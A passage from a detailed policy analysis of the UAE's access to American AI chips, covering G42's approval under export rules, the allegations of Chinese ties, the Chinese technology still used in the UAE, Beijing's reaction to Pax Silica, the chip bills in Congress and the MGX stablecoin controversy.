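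The rule itself better supports the headquarters test, which Morrison Foerster favour, because BIS describes the eight approved American firms as "U.S.-headquartered". A company's headquarters is where its leaders make decisions, and G42's leaders make them in Abu Dhabi, although its American business is growing. Core42 took 20 megawatts in a Minneapolis data centre in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

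BIS has used an ownership test elsewhere. Under its Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, also apply to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed companies, as Squire Patton Boggs explain. BIS has paused the rule until 10 January 2027, according to Kharon, and it would not apply to G42 anyway. But the rule suggests that 50% ownership is a natural threshold for BIS to choose.

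A company can remain under Emirati control even after Americans buy a majority of it. If American funds bought 51% of G42 but Emirati shareholders kept 49% and a veto over the budget and the choice of chief executive, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could still treat G42 as foreign-controlled, because its test is who can decide important matters. The buyer would matter too, because Microsoft could send in engineers and run the clusters, whereas a pension fund would learn little about who was using the chips.

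A new American company that owns only the chips seems more likely than a sale of the whole group, because the Emirati state would be reluctant to hand G42's health-care and satellite businesses to foreign owners. The new company would need its own place on the approved list. Abu Dhabi would keep the land, the power supply and the permits, and could keep the buildings through Khazna. So even under the strictest test, the Emirati government could make it very hard for an American owner to operate.

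BIS could still remove an American-owned G42 from the approved list, so TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing. Ownership would change enforcement more, because American courts could order an American parent to hand over records and could punish its managers, which is much harder to do with a company in Abu Dhabi.

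### The allegations against G42

Most of the case against G42 comes from unnamed officials who described classified intelligence to newspapers, so outsiders cannot test it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao. The report's conclusions are not public, according to The Decoder. American officials had also warned that China might be using G42 to spy on the United States. They feared that advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data could reach China through the company.

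Xiao faced questions about the story on stage at a conference in Abu Dhabi that week and said he had not finished reading it, according to Fortune (2023). He defended the company's handling of data. "We make sure there is no leakage of sensitive information," Confino quoted him as saying.

Some of the suspicion concerns Xiao's career. He was born in China and educated in the United States, and he ran the AI division of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company, before he led G42. According to Nasha Niva's summary of the Journal's account, DarkMatter helped the Emirati authorities spy on rivals, activists and journalists. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* adds that several former American contractors later became part of a federal hacking investigation. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee point out that Xiao gave up his American citizenship and once ran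 a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. One of the app's founders publicly defended it when that allegation first appeared.

The most serious allegation is that G42 passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. It comes from a 2022 American intelligence assessment, which the Financial Times reported on in October 2025. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from American technology, but chose to negotiate.

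The intelligence assessment could be wrong, and it predates G42's break with Huawei, so it is weak evidence of what the company does now. Senate Banking Democrats overstate the finding when they write that officials "reportedly caught" the company making the transfer. But the Biden administration is unlikely to have considered a blacklisting if it had thought the intelligence worthless. Outsiders cannot responsibly say whether the transfer took place without seeing the underlying evidence.

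Others draw a more favourable conclusion from the same history. The CIA's work in Abu Dhabi helped ease suspicion of G42, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal investigation. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Supporters of the chip sales also argued that refusing them would push the UAE towards Beijing.

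The Chinese state newspaper Global Times used the investigation to argue, in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), that "national security" was a pretext for unfair competition. It said that American spies had found nothing beyond normal business dealings, and that G42 got its licences after replacing Chinese equipment with Cisco's. American suppliers did gain from the switch, but the claim that the spies found nothing is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account of intelligence that contradicted Xiao's promises.

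Gannon has since left the CIA and become a consultant who connects American businesspeople with Emirati officials. He is one of the best-informed witnesses in G42's favour, and he now has a commercial interest in good relations with Abu Dhabi, though this does not show that his assessment was wrong.

### Which safeguards answer which concerns

| Safeguard | Concern it addresses | What it leaves open |
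|---|---|---|
| Removing Huawei equipment | Chinese access through hardware or maintenance | Who rents the chips |
| Giving up Chinese shareholdings | Chinese influence through G42's investments | The same Abu Dhabi network still has the holdings |
| Microsoft's audit rights | Misuse of Microsoft's technology | Clusters that Microsoft does not supply or run |
| BIS officer and site inspections | Physical diversion | Remote use |
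| Compliance system and US monitoring | Remote use by excluded customers | Front companies, and clusters that G42 does not own |
| American ownership | Weak legal power over the owner | Who uses the chips each day |

Physical diversion of chips from the Abu Dhabi campus now looks like a smaller risk than remote use by a disguised customer. The site is large and well known, American companies work there, and G42 would lose far more from a smuggling scandal than it could earn by selling a few hundred chips. The monitoring system is the only safeguard aimed directly at disguised remote use, so the details that neither government has published about the system matter more than the nationality of G42's shareholders.

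None of these measures would reliably prevent the kind of transfer alleged in the missile case. Engineers can pass on what they know or copy a software file without moving a chip or letting an outsider log in. Screening staff and restricting access to sensitive code would help, but G42 has disclosed little about what it does in either area. The safeguards also focus on China and offer almost no protection against the Emirati state using the chips for surveillance, although DarkMatter's history is one reason some Americans distrusted G42.

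Other Emirati companies will probably have to take at least some of the same steps. Morgan Lewis expects the existing compliance frameworks to shape what American officials ask of them. A mid-sized cloud company in Dubai could replace its Huawei servers, screen its customers and let inspectors examine its logs. But it would not have the UAE's national security adviser as its chairman, as G42 does, and it would be unlikely to attract an investment like Microsoft's $1.5 billion in G42, which came with a board seat.

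## Which Chinese technology the UAE still uses

G42's promise to drop Huawei applied only to G42. The UAE's mobile operators still work with Huawei, Baidu runs driverless taxis in Dubai, and Chinese companies are supplying the panels and batteries for a giant solar plant that may power data centres. Chinese suppliers' position has weakened most in advanced chips and the data centres that house them, where the United States sets the conditions.

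### Mobile networks

Both national operators have taken on new projects with Huawei since the launch of Pax Silica. On 17 December, the week after the launch, Huawei announced that du had signed a three-year agreement with the company (*du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A*, 2025). The agreement followed the deployment of a microwave link that carries 25 gigabits per second between a mast and the rest of the network, so du does not have to lay fibre to the site. The link is part of du's move to 5G-Advanced, a faster version of 5G.

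In March 2026, two months after the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, du and Huawei agreed to work on a second phase of 5G-Advanced with peak speeds of 10 gigabits per second, according to RCR Wireless' *Du targets 10Gbps 5G-A upgrade with Huawei*. They want to improve coverage inside malls, airports and hotels, and du is considering uses such as self-driving vehicles. In April, e& tested network slicing with Huawei, according to Mid-East.Info's *e& and Huawei redefine 5G-Advanced with intelligent dynamic network slicing* (2026). Slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, so an operator can, for example, guarantee capacity to a hospital even when many people nearby are streaming video.

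Only the December agreement seems to involve purchases, since the March one is a memorandum of understanding and the April project was a trial. None of the announcements gives Huawei's share of either network, and Ericsson and Nokia also sell to Emirati operators. But du and e& would be unlikely to publicise this work if they were about to remove Huawei's equipment.

In 2021 American officials pressed the UAE to remove Huawei from its mobile networks as a condition of buying F-35 fighter jets. That December the UAE suspended talks on the purchase, citing cost and limits on how it could use the aircraft, among other reasons. The next opportunity to replace Huawei may come with 6G. The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026) reports that American and Emirati officials have mentioned 6G as an area for cooperation under Pax Silica. Operators will be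 buying new radio equipment then anyway, so changing supplier would cost them less.

### Cloud services and AI models

Alibaba has run a cloud region in Dubai since 2016 and opened a second data centre there in October 2025. An Emirati company can store its data with Alibaba and run Alibaba's Qwen models without dealing with an American cloud company. But Alibaba would need an American licence to install Nvidia GB300s in Dubai, so it will struggle to match what Microsoft can offer there.

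Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in neighbouring Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 BytePlus, a ByteDance company, and the Saudi operator Mobily announced a cloud region in Riyadh with a joint investment of more than $150 million, according to *التعاون الصيني الخليجي في الذكاء الاصطناعي يسجل تقدما ملموسا* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Riyadh is less than 1,000 kilometres from Dubai, close enough to serve Emirati customers that are allowed to keep their data abroad.

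Chinese models reach the UAE more easily than Chinese cloud services do. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models as open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model. Downloading them requires no contract and doesn't appear in trade statistics. In September 2025, G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Nearly two years earlier, G42 had said it could not work with both the American and Chinese sides.

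This kind of dependence is mild, though Alibaba could stop publishing new models. Some critics see a bigger risk. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026) records a Chinese state television reporter asking about The Economist's claim that China's open-source AI is a trap. For a model that runs on Emirati computers, the trap would have to be that users come to rely on the next release, or that the weights contain hidden behaviour that testing missed.

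Chinese companies and institutions are also helping to train the people who will choose these systems. Xinhua reported that Zayed University in Dubai has made Huawei's academy part of the core curriculum at its technology college, with AI and cloud computing courses that count towards degrees. Graduates who learned cloud computing on Huawei's tools will probably find them easier to recommend. Xinhua also reported that a delegation of Emirati AI specialists visited Beijing and Shanghai in October under a government programme.

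### Cameras, cars and robots

The Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua have regional offices in Dubai, and SenseTime, which sells facial recognition, chose Abu Dhabi for its regional headquarters in 2019. These offices are weak evidence of what Emirati police use. All three companies have been on the American Entity List since 2019. The list restricts what they can buy from American suppliers but does not forbid Emirati cities from buying their products.

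Chinese companies are much more visible on the roads. In April 2026 Baidu and Dubai Taxi launched Apollo Go, a commercial driverless taxi service, according to Xinhua. In Abu Dhabi passengers can order a driverless car from the Chinese company WeRide through Uber, so an American company helps sell a Chinese product. The United States is phasing Chinese software out of new connected cars because it fears spying and remote interference, but the restriction covers only cars sold in the United States.

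Robots are at an earlier stage. *Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape* (Essaid, 2026) reported in October that the Chinese company LinkerBot was exploring partnerships in the UAE, which is still far from making a sale.

### The round-the-clock solar project

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned clean-energy company, is building a solar plant with enough batteries to deliver one gigawatt day and night. It named its preferred suppliers and contractors in January 2025 (Masdar, 2025), and some of the contracts have since changed.

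| Part of the project | Preferred companies, January 2025 | Contracts reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 5.2 GW | JinkoSolar and JA Solar, 2.6 GW each | JinkoSolar, 2 GW |
| Batteries, 19 GWh | CATL, all of it | Sungrow, 7.5 GWh |
| Inverters | None named | Sungrow, 2.6 GW |
| Construction | POWERCHINA and Larsen & Toubro | Both at work since October 2025 |

Every company in the table is Chinese except Larsen & Toubro, which is Indian. MEED's *JinkoSolar signs 2GW deal for Abu Dhabi solar project* reports the JinkoSolar contract, and Sungrow (2026) announced its own contract in May. Sungrow's batteries make up about 40% of the total battery capacity. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Masdar picks Sungrow as supplier for world's largest 24/7 renewable energy project*, it was unclear whether CATL would supply the other 11.5 gigawatt-hours or Masdar would bring in another supplier.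 Masdar has given part of one Chinese company's expected share to another Chinese company, so the change is not a move away from China.

Sungrow's batteries will charge for eight hours a day and discharge for sixteen. If the other batteries do the same, the full 19 gigawatt-hours would supply about 1.2 gigawatts for sixteen hours, enough for the promised gigawatt with some left for losses. The plant would produce nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, about what Stargate UAE would need at full capacity.

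Given that match, a connection between the two projects is plausible but unconfirmed. Masdar and its partner, the state power buyer EWEC, have said the plant will supply the AI sector, but as of May they had not named a data centre. The plant should start operating in 2027. If it feeds the general grid, nobody will be able to trace its electricity to particular chips, and the campus would depend on Chinese equipment in the same way as any other electricity user in Abu Dhabi.

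Beijing would find it hard to exploit the UAE's dependence on Chinese solar panels once they are installed, because panels work for decades without their maker's support. Inverters and batteries are a bit more exposed because they run on software and need spare parts, and Western officials have worried that a Chinese supplier with remote access could switch them off. Masdar could reduce that risk by blocking outside connections. China would have more leverage over future plants, and Masdar and EWEC want to build 30 gigawatts more solar capacity and 8 gigawatts of batteries.

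### Trade, investment and new agreements

Non-oil trade between the UAE and China reached $111.5 billion in 2025, up 24.5% from the year before, according to Aletihad. China accounted for about 11% of the UAE's non-oil trade. It is the UAE's largest source of imports but only the eleventh-largest destination for its non-oil exports.

Trade with China was slower in the first half of 2026. Dubai Media Office's *UAE non-oil foreign trade approaches AED2 trillion in H1 2026* puts it at 180.7 billion dirhams (about $49 billion), roughly 9% of the total. Doubling that gives $98 billion for the year, less than in 2025. The war with Iran may have disrupted shipping, or trade may pick up in the second half, as it often does. China was still the UAE's largest trading partner by a wide margin.

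American trade with the UAE reached a record $39 billion in 2025, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* (2026). The two totals come from different governments and differ slightly in coverage, but China's is clearly much larger. Neither total measures dependence in AI, because both count goods by price rather than by how hard they are to replace. The UAE could replace Chinese phone cases within weeks, much faster than it could replace GB300s.

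Ibrahim, writing in Aletihad, cites the state news agency's statement that the UAE has invested $10 billion in a joint fund with China. That is probably the size of the whole fund, because the two governments agreed in 2015 to contribute half each. A more recent investment was in AI itself. Xinhua reported that ADIA, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, was a cornerstone investor when the Chinese model developer MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. The listing took place in January 2026, days before the UAE signed the Declaration. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees ADIA and chairs G42, so his business network was buying shares in a Chinese AI company even though G42 gave up Chinese AI equipment.

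The UAE and China have kept up public contacts throughout. China's foreign minister visited Abu Dhabi on 12 and 13 December 2025, just as Pax Silica was starting in Washington. The ministers' joint statement welcomed progress "across all fields", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed, Chinese Foreign Minister affirm depth of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2025). Two weeks after the UAE joined the coalition, its finance ministry sought Chinese business at a forum in Hong Kong. The UAE has issued more than 14,500 business licences to Chinese firms, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE strengthens partnerships with Chinese companies*.

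The largest set of new agreements came in April 2026, when the UAE and China signed 24, according to Gulf News' *UAE and China sign 24 deals to push trade past $100 billion*. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the trade minister who had attended the Pax Silica signing three months earlier, praised the partnership with China. The signing coincided with an official visit to China by Abu Dhabi's crown prince, according to HiDubai Focus' *UAE and China deepen economic ties with 24 agreements*, which describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums rarely oblige anyone to buy anything, so they are better evidence of the political mood than of future supply.

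Oil also ties the two countries together. *The next phase of UAE-China energy co-operation* (Ma, 2026) argues that years of joint work have made China's state oil company CNPC and Abu Dhabi's ADNOC "more than buyer and producer". The National published the article on 2 November, the day Abu Dhabi signed its agreements with OpenAI.

Most of the changes announced publicly since January are new or larger Chinese projects. Emirati buyers may have cancelled others without saying so, because a company that drops a Chinese bidder to please Washington has no reason to publicize it.

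### How Beijing responded to Pax Silica

China's government has criticised Pax Silica as an American project but has mostly avoided criticising the countries that joined it. In an early official reaction on 24 December 2025, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office responded to Taiwan's presence at the first summit by objecting to the United States giving a platform to supporters of Taiwanese independence, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities' bottomless flattery of foreign powers and betrayal of Taiwan*.

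In February Global Times published a discussion among three Chinese scholars who took the coalition seriously. Li Zheng, of a Beijing institute for international relations, argued that Washington was moving from blocking China to reorganising the whole industry, including minerals, energy and finance, around itself. Li expected members to gradually turn American controls into their own laws and business practices. In the UAE, G42 has done this by building a compliance system to meet American requirements, but the mobile operators have not.

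Another contributor, Zhang Weiwei, warned that developing countries would end up on the edge of a system centred on the United States. This partly fits the UAE, which cannot fill its own data centres without American permission. But that permission has become easier to get since the UAE joined Pax Silica, and Chinese suppliers of batteries and mobile equipment remain an alternative, both of which are unusual for a dependent country.

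China's foreign ministry spoke more directly in August, after Reuters reported on a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft urged them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (ChinaTechNews.com, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposed taking sides on AI and that all countries had the right to choose their partners (People's Daily Online, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). Taken literally, that right also covers the UAE's choice of American chips.

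Chinese criticism sharpened after the San Francisco Declaration in November, but its target was still Washington. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and lose their companies customers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected at its briefing on 16 November. That briefing opened with questions about a coming summit of the Chinese, American and Russian presidents (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026), so Beijing had a reason to avoid a larger quarrel that week.

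Also on 16 November, Xinhua's Arabic service published its article on the "tangible progress" of Chinese-Gulf cooperation in AI, covering the robotaxis, the university courses and ADIA's investments. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the article fits the rest of China's approach of reminding Gulf governments what they buy from China. Threatening the UAE would endanger those sales and strengthen the American argument that Chinese suppliers are a risk.

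### Excluded, tolerated and untouched

Which Chinese technology the United States considers acceptable has to be inferred from export rules, the conditions on G42 and what American officials have tolerated, because no single American document sets it out.

| Status | Chinese supply | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Huawei equipment in G42's data centres; Huawei's Ascend AI chips | A condition of trusting G42; a warning that using the chips may break export rules |
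| Tolerated | Huawei in mobile networks; Alibaba's cloud in Dubai; surveillance equipment from blacklisted companies; ADIA's stake in MiniMax | Pressure on the UAE, or limits on part of the supplier's business, but Emirati customers may still buy |
| Untouched | Solar panels and batteries; robotaxis and robots; open-weight models; university courses | No American rule against ordinary Emirati use |

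The exclusion of Huawei's Ascend chips is the most surprising, because neither the seller nor an Emirati buyer would be American. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using the chips risked violating American export controls. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing those controls. BIS reasons that Huawei probably had the chips designed or made with American technology and without the required permission. American law forbids anyone to buy or use an item knowing that someone broke the export rules to produce or supply it. An Emirati company could therefore face penalties for installing Ascend chips in its own building, and doing so would be unwise for a company that also wants Nvidia chips.

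Commercial interest may partly explain which Chinese technology Washington objects to in the UAE. It objects to chips, where American companies have something better to sell, and tolerates Huawei's mobile equipment, where the main alternatives are Swedish and Finnish. It also tolerates solar panels and batteries, where Chinese companies are hard to beat on price. But commercial interest doesn't explain robotaxis, because Waymo and Tesla are American and Washington has not visibly asked Dubai to wait for them.

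The sensitivity of the data is a weaker explanation. A mobile network carries the location of nearly everyone in the country, and a robotaxi films the streets all day, while a server in G42's data centre may hold nothing more sensitive than a hospital's appointment list. If privacy or spying were the main concern, Huawei's radio equipment should have been removed first.

In most cases, whether the UAE still uses a Chinese technology depends on how close it is to American chips. Huawei's servers stood in the same buildings where G42 wanted to install Nvidia's, and Huawei's engineers could have had reasons to visit. The Americans could also enforce the condition that G42 remove Huawei's equipment by withholding the chips. A data centre needs the batteries on the grid, but they don't let their maker see what the chips are doing. The mobile operators e& and du are not on BIS's approved list,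 so they have not needed to satisfy BIS in the same way.

If this explanation is right, the operators could lose their freedom if they ask Washington for more. If du applied for thousands of GB300s, for example, it would face questions about its three-year agreement with Huawei. For now, du can avoid those questions by acting as a landlord. It is building a large data centre for Microsoft, which has its own approval to import chips.

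### An Emirati model on Chinese weights and American chips

The Emirati model K2 Think combines Chinese and American technology. It is built on a Chinese base model and runs on processors from Cerebras, a Californian company in which G42 bought a stake.

American export rules generally do not depend on where a model came from, and MBZUAI did not have to give Alibaba access to a data centre to modify the Qwen weights. The rules allow the use of a Chinese base model as long as whoever runs the chips in the UAE has approval or a licence and nobody is building weapons. The Pax Silica texts do not forbid it either.

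BIS's November rule on remote access could apply if an Emirati company had a Chinese developer train a model itself in Abu Dhabi, because a company headquartered in China would then be using American chips there. Saudi Arabia's Humain has commissioned similar work from China's MiniMax, which made an Arabic model, Humain-M3, from its own open-weight M3. MiniMax trained M3 further on more than a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic text, and Humain says the new model had the highest average score on seven Arabic tests, according to Xinhua. The Xinhua article does not say where the training took place.

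Even so, the rule would probably not stop the project, because MiniMax could adapt a model for an Emirati customer without crossing the threshold. If M3 uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, as MiniMax's earlier M2 did, training it on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² calculations, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. The November rule sets the threshold at roughly 200 GB300s. Running at a third of their rated speed, that many chips would finish in about four days, or in under six weeks for a model ten times as large.

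Washington could still change which Chinese technology it accepts in the UAE. In July 2026 American officials said they would investigate Chinese AI companies for distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, and might impose sanctions. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) called the accusations groundless. Adding Alibaba to the Entity List would restrict what Americans could sell it, but would not by itself outlaw using a copy of Qwen in Abu Dhabi. Full financial sanctions would cause more difficulty, because American cloud and chip companies might refuse to host anything derived from Alibaba's work until their lawyers approved it.

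MBZUAI has already reduced its exposure to that risk. In January 2026 it released a second version of K2 Think, this time built on a base model it trained itself.

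## What could reduce the UAE's access

A country's dependence on a supply is determined by who can withdraw it and how much money and time it would take to replace. MBZUAI replaced Alibaba's base model with one of its own in about four months, but nobody in Abu Dhabi can replace an Nvidia chip that way. The same test applies to what the United States gets from the UAE.

| Supply | Who can withdraw it | Cost of replacing it |
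|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for the UAE | BIS, within days | Nothing equal exists outside American control |
| American operators and tenants for the campus | The companies, or Washington | Most new tenants would need BIS approval too |
| American air defence for the UAE | Washington | Israeli and Korean systems could cover part of it, over years |
| Emirati capital for the United States | Abu Dhabi, gradually | Dearer finance, mainly for the largest AI companies |
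| Power and buildings for American companies | Abu Dhabi | A year or two of building elsewhere |
| Bases and wartime help for the United States | Abu Dhabi | Other Gulf hosts, at a military cost while Iran remains hostile |

The United States and the UAE could each hurt the other, but the United States could do so much faster. BIS can stop a shipment within a week, whereas most of what the UAE could withhold would take months or years to affect the United States.

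### What Washington can do alone

The easiest way for BIS to reduce access is to let G42's approval lapse, which will happen if it publishes nothing before 6 April 2027. New deliveries to the company would then need licences again. BIS can also remove a company from the approved list without asking for public comment. It can delay applications from unlisted companies, which is probably the hardest move to protest against, because a company that has waited five months cannot tell whether it is being punished or BIS has a backlog.

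BIS could also tighten the rules for the whole country, as it did for Singapore and four other countries in November. The Commerce Department issued that rule without prior notice, after Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion to decide which buyers need more safeguards.

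The November rule also suggests that new American restrictions on the UAE would hurt G42 more than American companies there. According to Morrison Foerster, shipments to the five countries need no licence if they go to qualifying companies headquartered in the US and the exporter reports them. A similar rule for the UAE would let Microsoft and OpenAI keep importing chips while G42 had to apply for licences.

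None of these steps would switch off the chips the UAE already has. Its computing capacity would first stop growing. Then, as newer processors did more work for the same electricity, its older clusters would become too expensive to run competitively. That might take three to five years, long enough for US policy or the president to change.

### What the UAE holds in return

Emirati officials mention capital more than any other asset. The pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years comes to $140 billion a year, which is huge for one small country but less so relative to the whole American economy. Nvidia alone expects revenue of about $130 billion in its current quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026). The money matters most to the few AI developers that need enormous funding rounds, because few investors can help lead a round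 of $122 billion, as MGX did for OpenAI. Abu Dhabi could decline the next round without breaking any contract, but it would give up a share in companies it badly wants to own.

The UAE's data-centre sites give it less leverage than they appear to. Economists who study mining and oil describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company has more bargaining power until it has made an investment it can't recover, and the host government can then demand better terms. In Abu Dhabi, the host has made much of that investment itself. Khazna has paid for buildings that are worth little without chips, while the American tenants bring equipment that they could ship home at some expense. With just 200 megawatts ready, closing the campus would only delay OpenAI. An Emirati threat to close it will carry more weight if the full gigawatt is running and OpenAI's customers rely on it.

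Military cooperation has probably been worth more than either. BIS cited the UAE's part in the war with Iran when it upgraded the country in July, and American forces still use Al Dhafra Air Base. But the UAE needs American protection at least as much as the Americans need the base, so threatening to close it would be reckless while Iranian missiles can reach the UAE. The war also earned the UAE American gratitude, but gratitude tends to fade, and much of it comes from one administration.

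### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was close to passing three chip bills in early December. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That month lawmakers also moved to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

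*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will very likely become law unless negotiators drop them at the last moment. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed that way in 2025.

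The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also act against Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centres abroad. BIS already restricts this remote use through its November rule, but a later administration could repeal a rule much more easily than a law. The Act would therefore make Core42 less likely ever to win back large Chinese customers.

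The act's other main provision would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. Early descriptions of the House version applied that review to China and other adversaries, which would leave the UAE out. If the final wording is broader, it would make little difference to G42 at first, because approved entities need no licence. It could matter a great deal after April 2027, when G42 might need a licence for every large delivery and its critics in Congress would have 30 days to try to block each one.

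The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported to the UAE. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers chips exported "to or within a foreign country", whether or not that country is friendly. Within a year of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to check whether chips had been diverted, such as software location checks or periodic site audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the audits need not be unannounced, so a dishonest operator could remove incriminating items before the auditors arrived.

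G42 could accept either method, since it has already promised to give American officials a view of its clusters. Audits would probably be harder for a small Emirati cloud company with no compliance department. Nvidia has begun to impose a similar requirement itself. Faisal also reports that on 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to install software that can track processors for American government audits.

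The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their own export controls. The UAE makes no advanced chips, so the act would not affect its imports. Over time, the act would hold back chip production at Huawei, the UAE's main alternative to American suppliers.

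Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, too late to decide the three bills. The outgoing Congress is handling those bills, and both parties support them. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for chip controls in November, according to Hancock.

The elections matter more for oversight than for legislation. The executive branch controls export licences, and Congress would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to revoke G42's approval by law. But a majority can summon officials and demand documents without the president's consent. If Democrats win the Senate, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, is in line to become its chair about three months before G42's approval expires. The committee handles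 export controls. BIS may still extend the approval, but its officials would have to expect questions under oath about the decision.

### MGX and the Trump family's crypto company

Warren has already indicated that she would ask about how MGX paid for an earlier investment. On the day of the July rule, which promised MGX favourable reviews, she called it "corrupt" because of that payment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and had paid in USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar) issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family.

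The issuer of a stablecoin takes in a dollar for each token, invests the dollars and keeps the interest. As long as Binance held the $2 billion in tokens, World Liberty could earn interest on that money. At 4%, that is $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Senate Banking Democrats cite.

Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, according to press reports that the Democrats summarise. At least $187 million of it reportedly went to Trump family entities at once. Peng Xiao, who runs G42, later joined World Liberty's board. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, so he was in business with the family of the president whose officials decide on those companies' access to chips.

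The administration's reply has been mostly indirect. The Commerce Department defended the rule on the same military grounds that BIS gave in the text and did not mention the stablecoin. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule showed the financial dealings had influenced it. This is weak evidence either way, because an official with such a motive would be unlikely to state it in the Federal Register.

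Some of the Democrats' evidence is weak. Their list of ten decisions that benefited the UAE includes the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that helped every country whose chip imports the rule would have capped. They also list the 35,000 chips for G42, but Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number on the same day, and the Democrats allege no Saudi stake in World Liberty. The sentence on MGX is harder to explain, because BIS singled out one investment firm for a favour and gave no reason. The reason may be innocent, since MGX helps finance data centres and might have to be a party to server purchases.

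The dispute threatens the UAE's access even if nobody did anything wrong. A later administration that believed Abu Dhabi had bought its approvals would want to review all of them, including those that rest on G42's compliance work. The promise to MGX, which is not in the regulations, would be dropped first. Paktechstan, the news site that published Faisal, reported in early December that the Senate had voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China. Since July, Warren had wanted Lutnick to testify about the UAE, and the subjects are close enough that she could raise both at the hearing.

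### Nvidia's new management and American buyers

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the board named chief financial officer Colette Kress interim leader, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). Huang had personally promoted Nvidia's sales to governments and knew the Gulf's rulers.

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the region was "pretty solid and institutional", and that losing Huang would slow it but not change its direction. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but check more carefully who uses the chips, and to announce fewer new deals. His forecast has held up so far. Nvidia set up a board-level committee on national security and export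 controls on 17 November, and the tracking software followed two weeks later.

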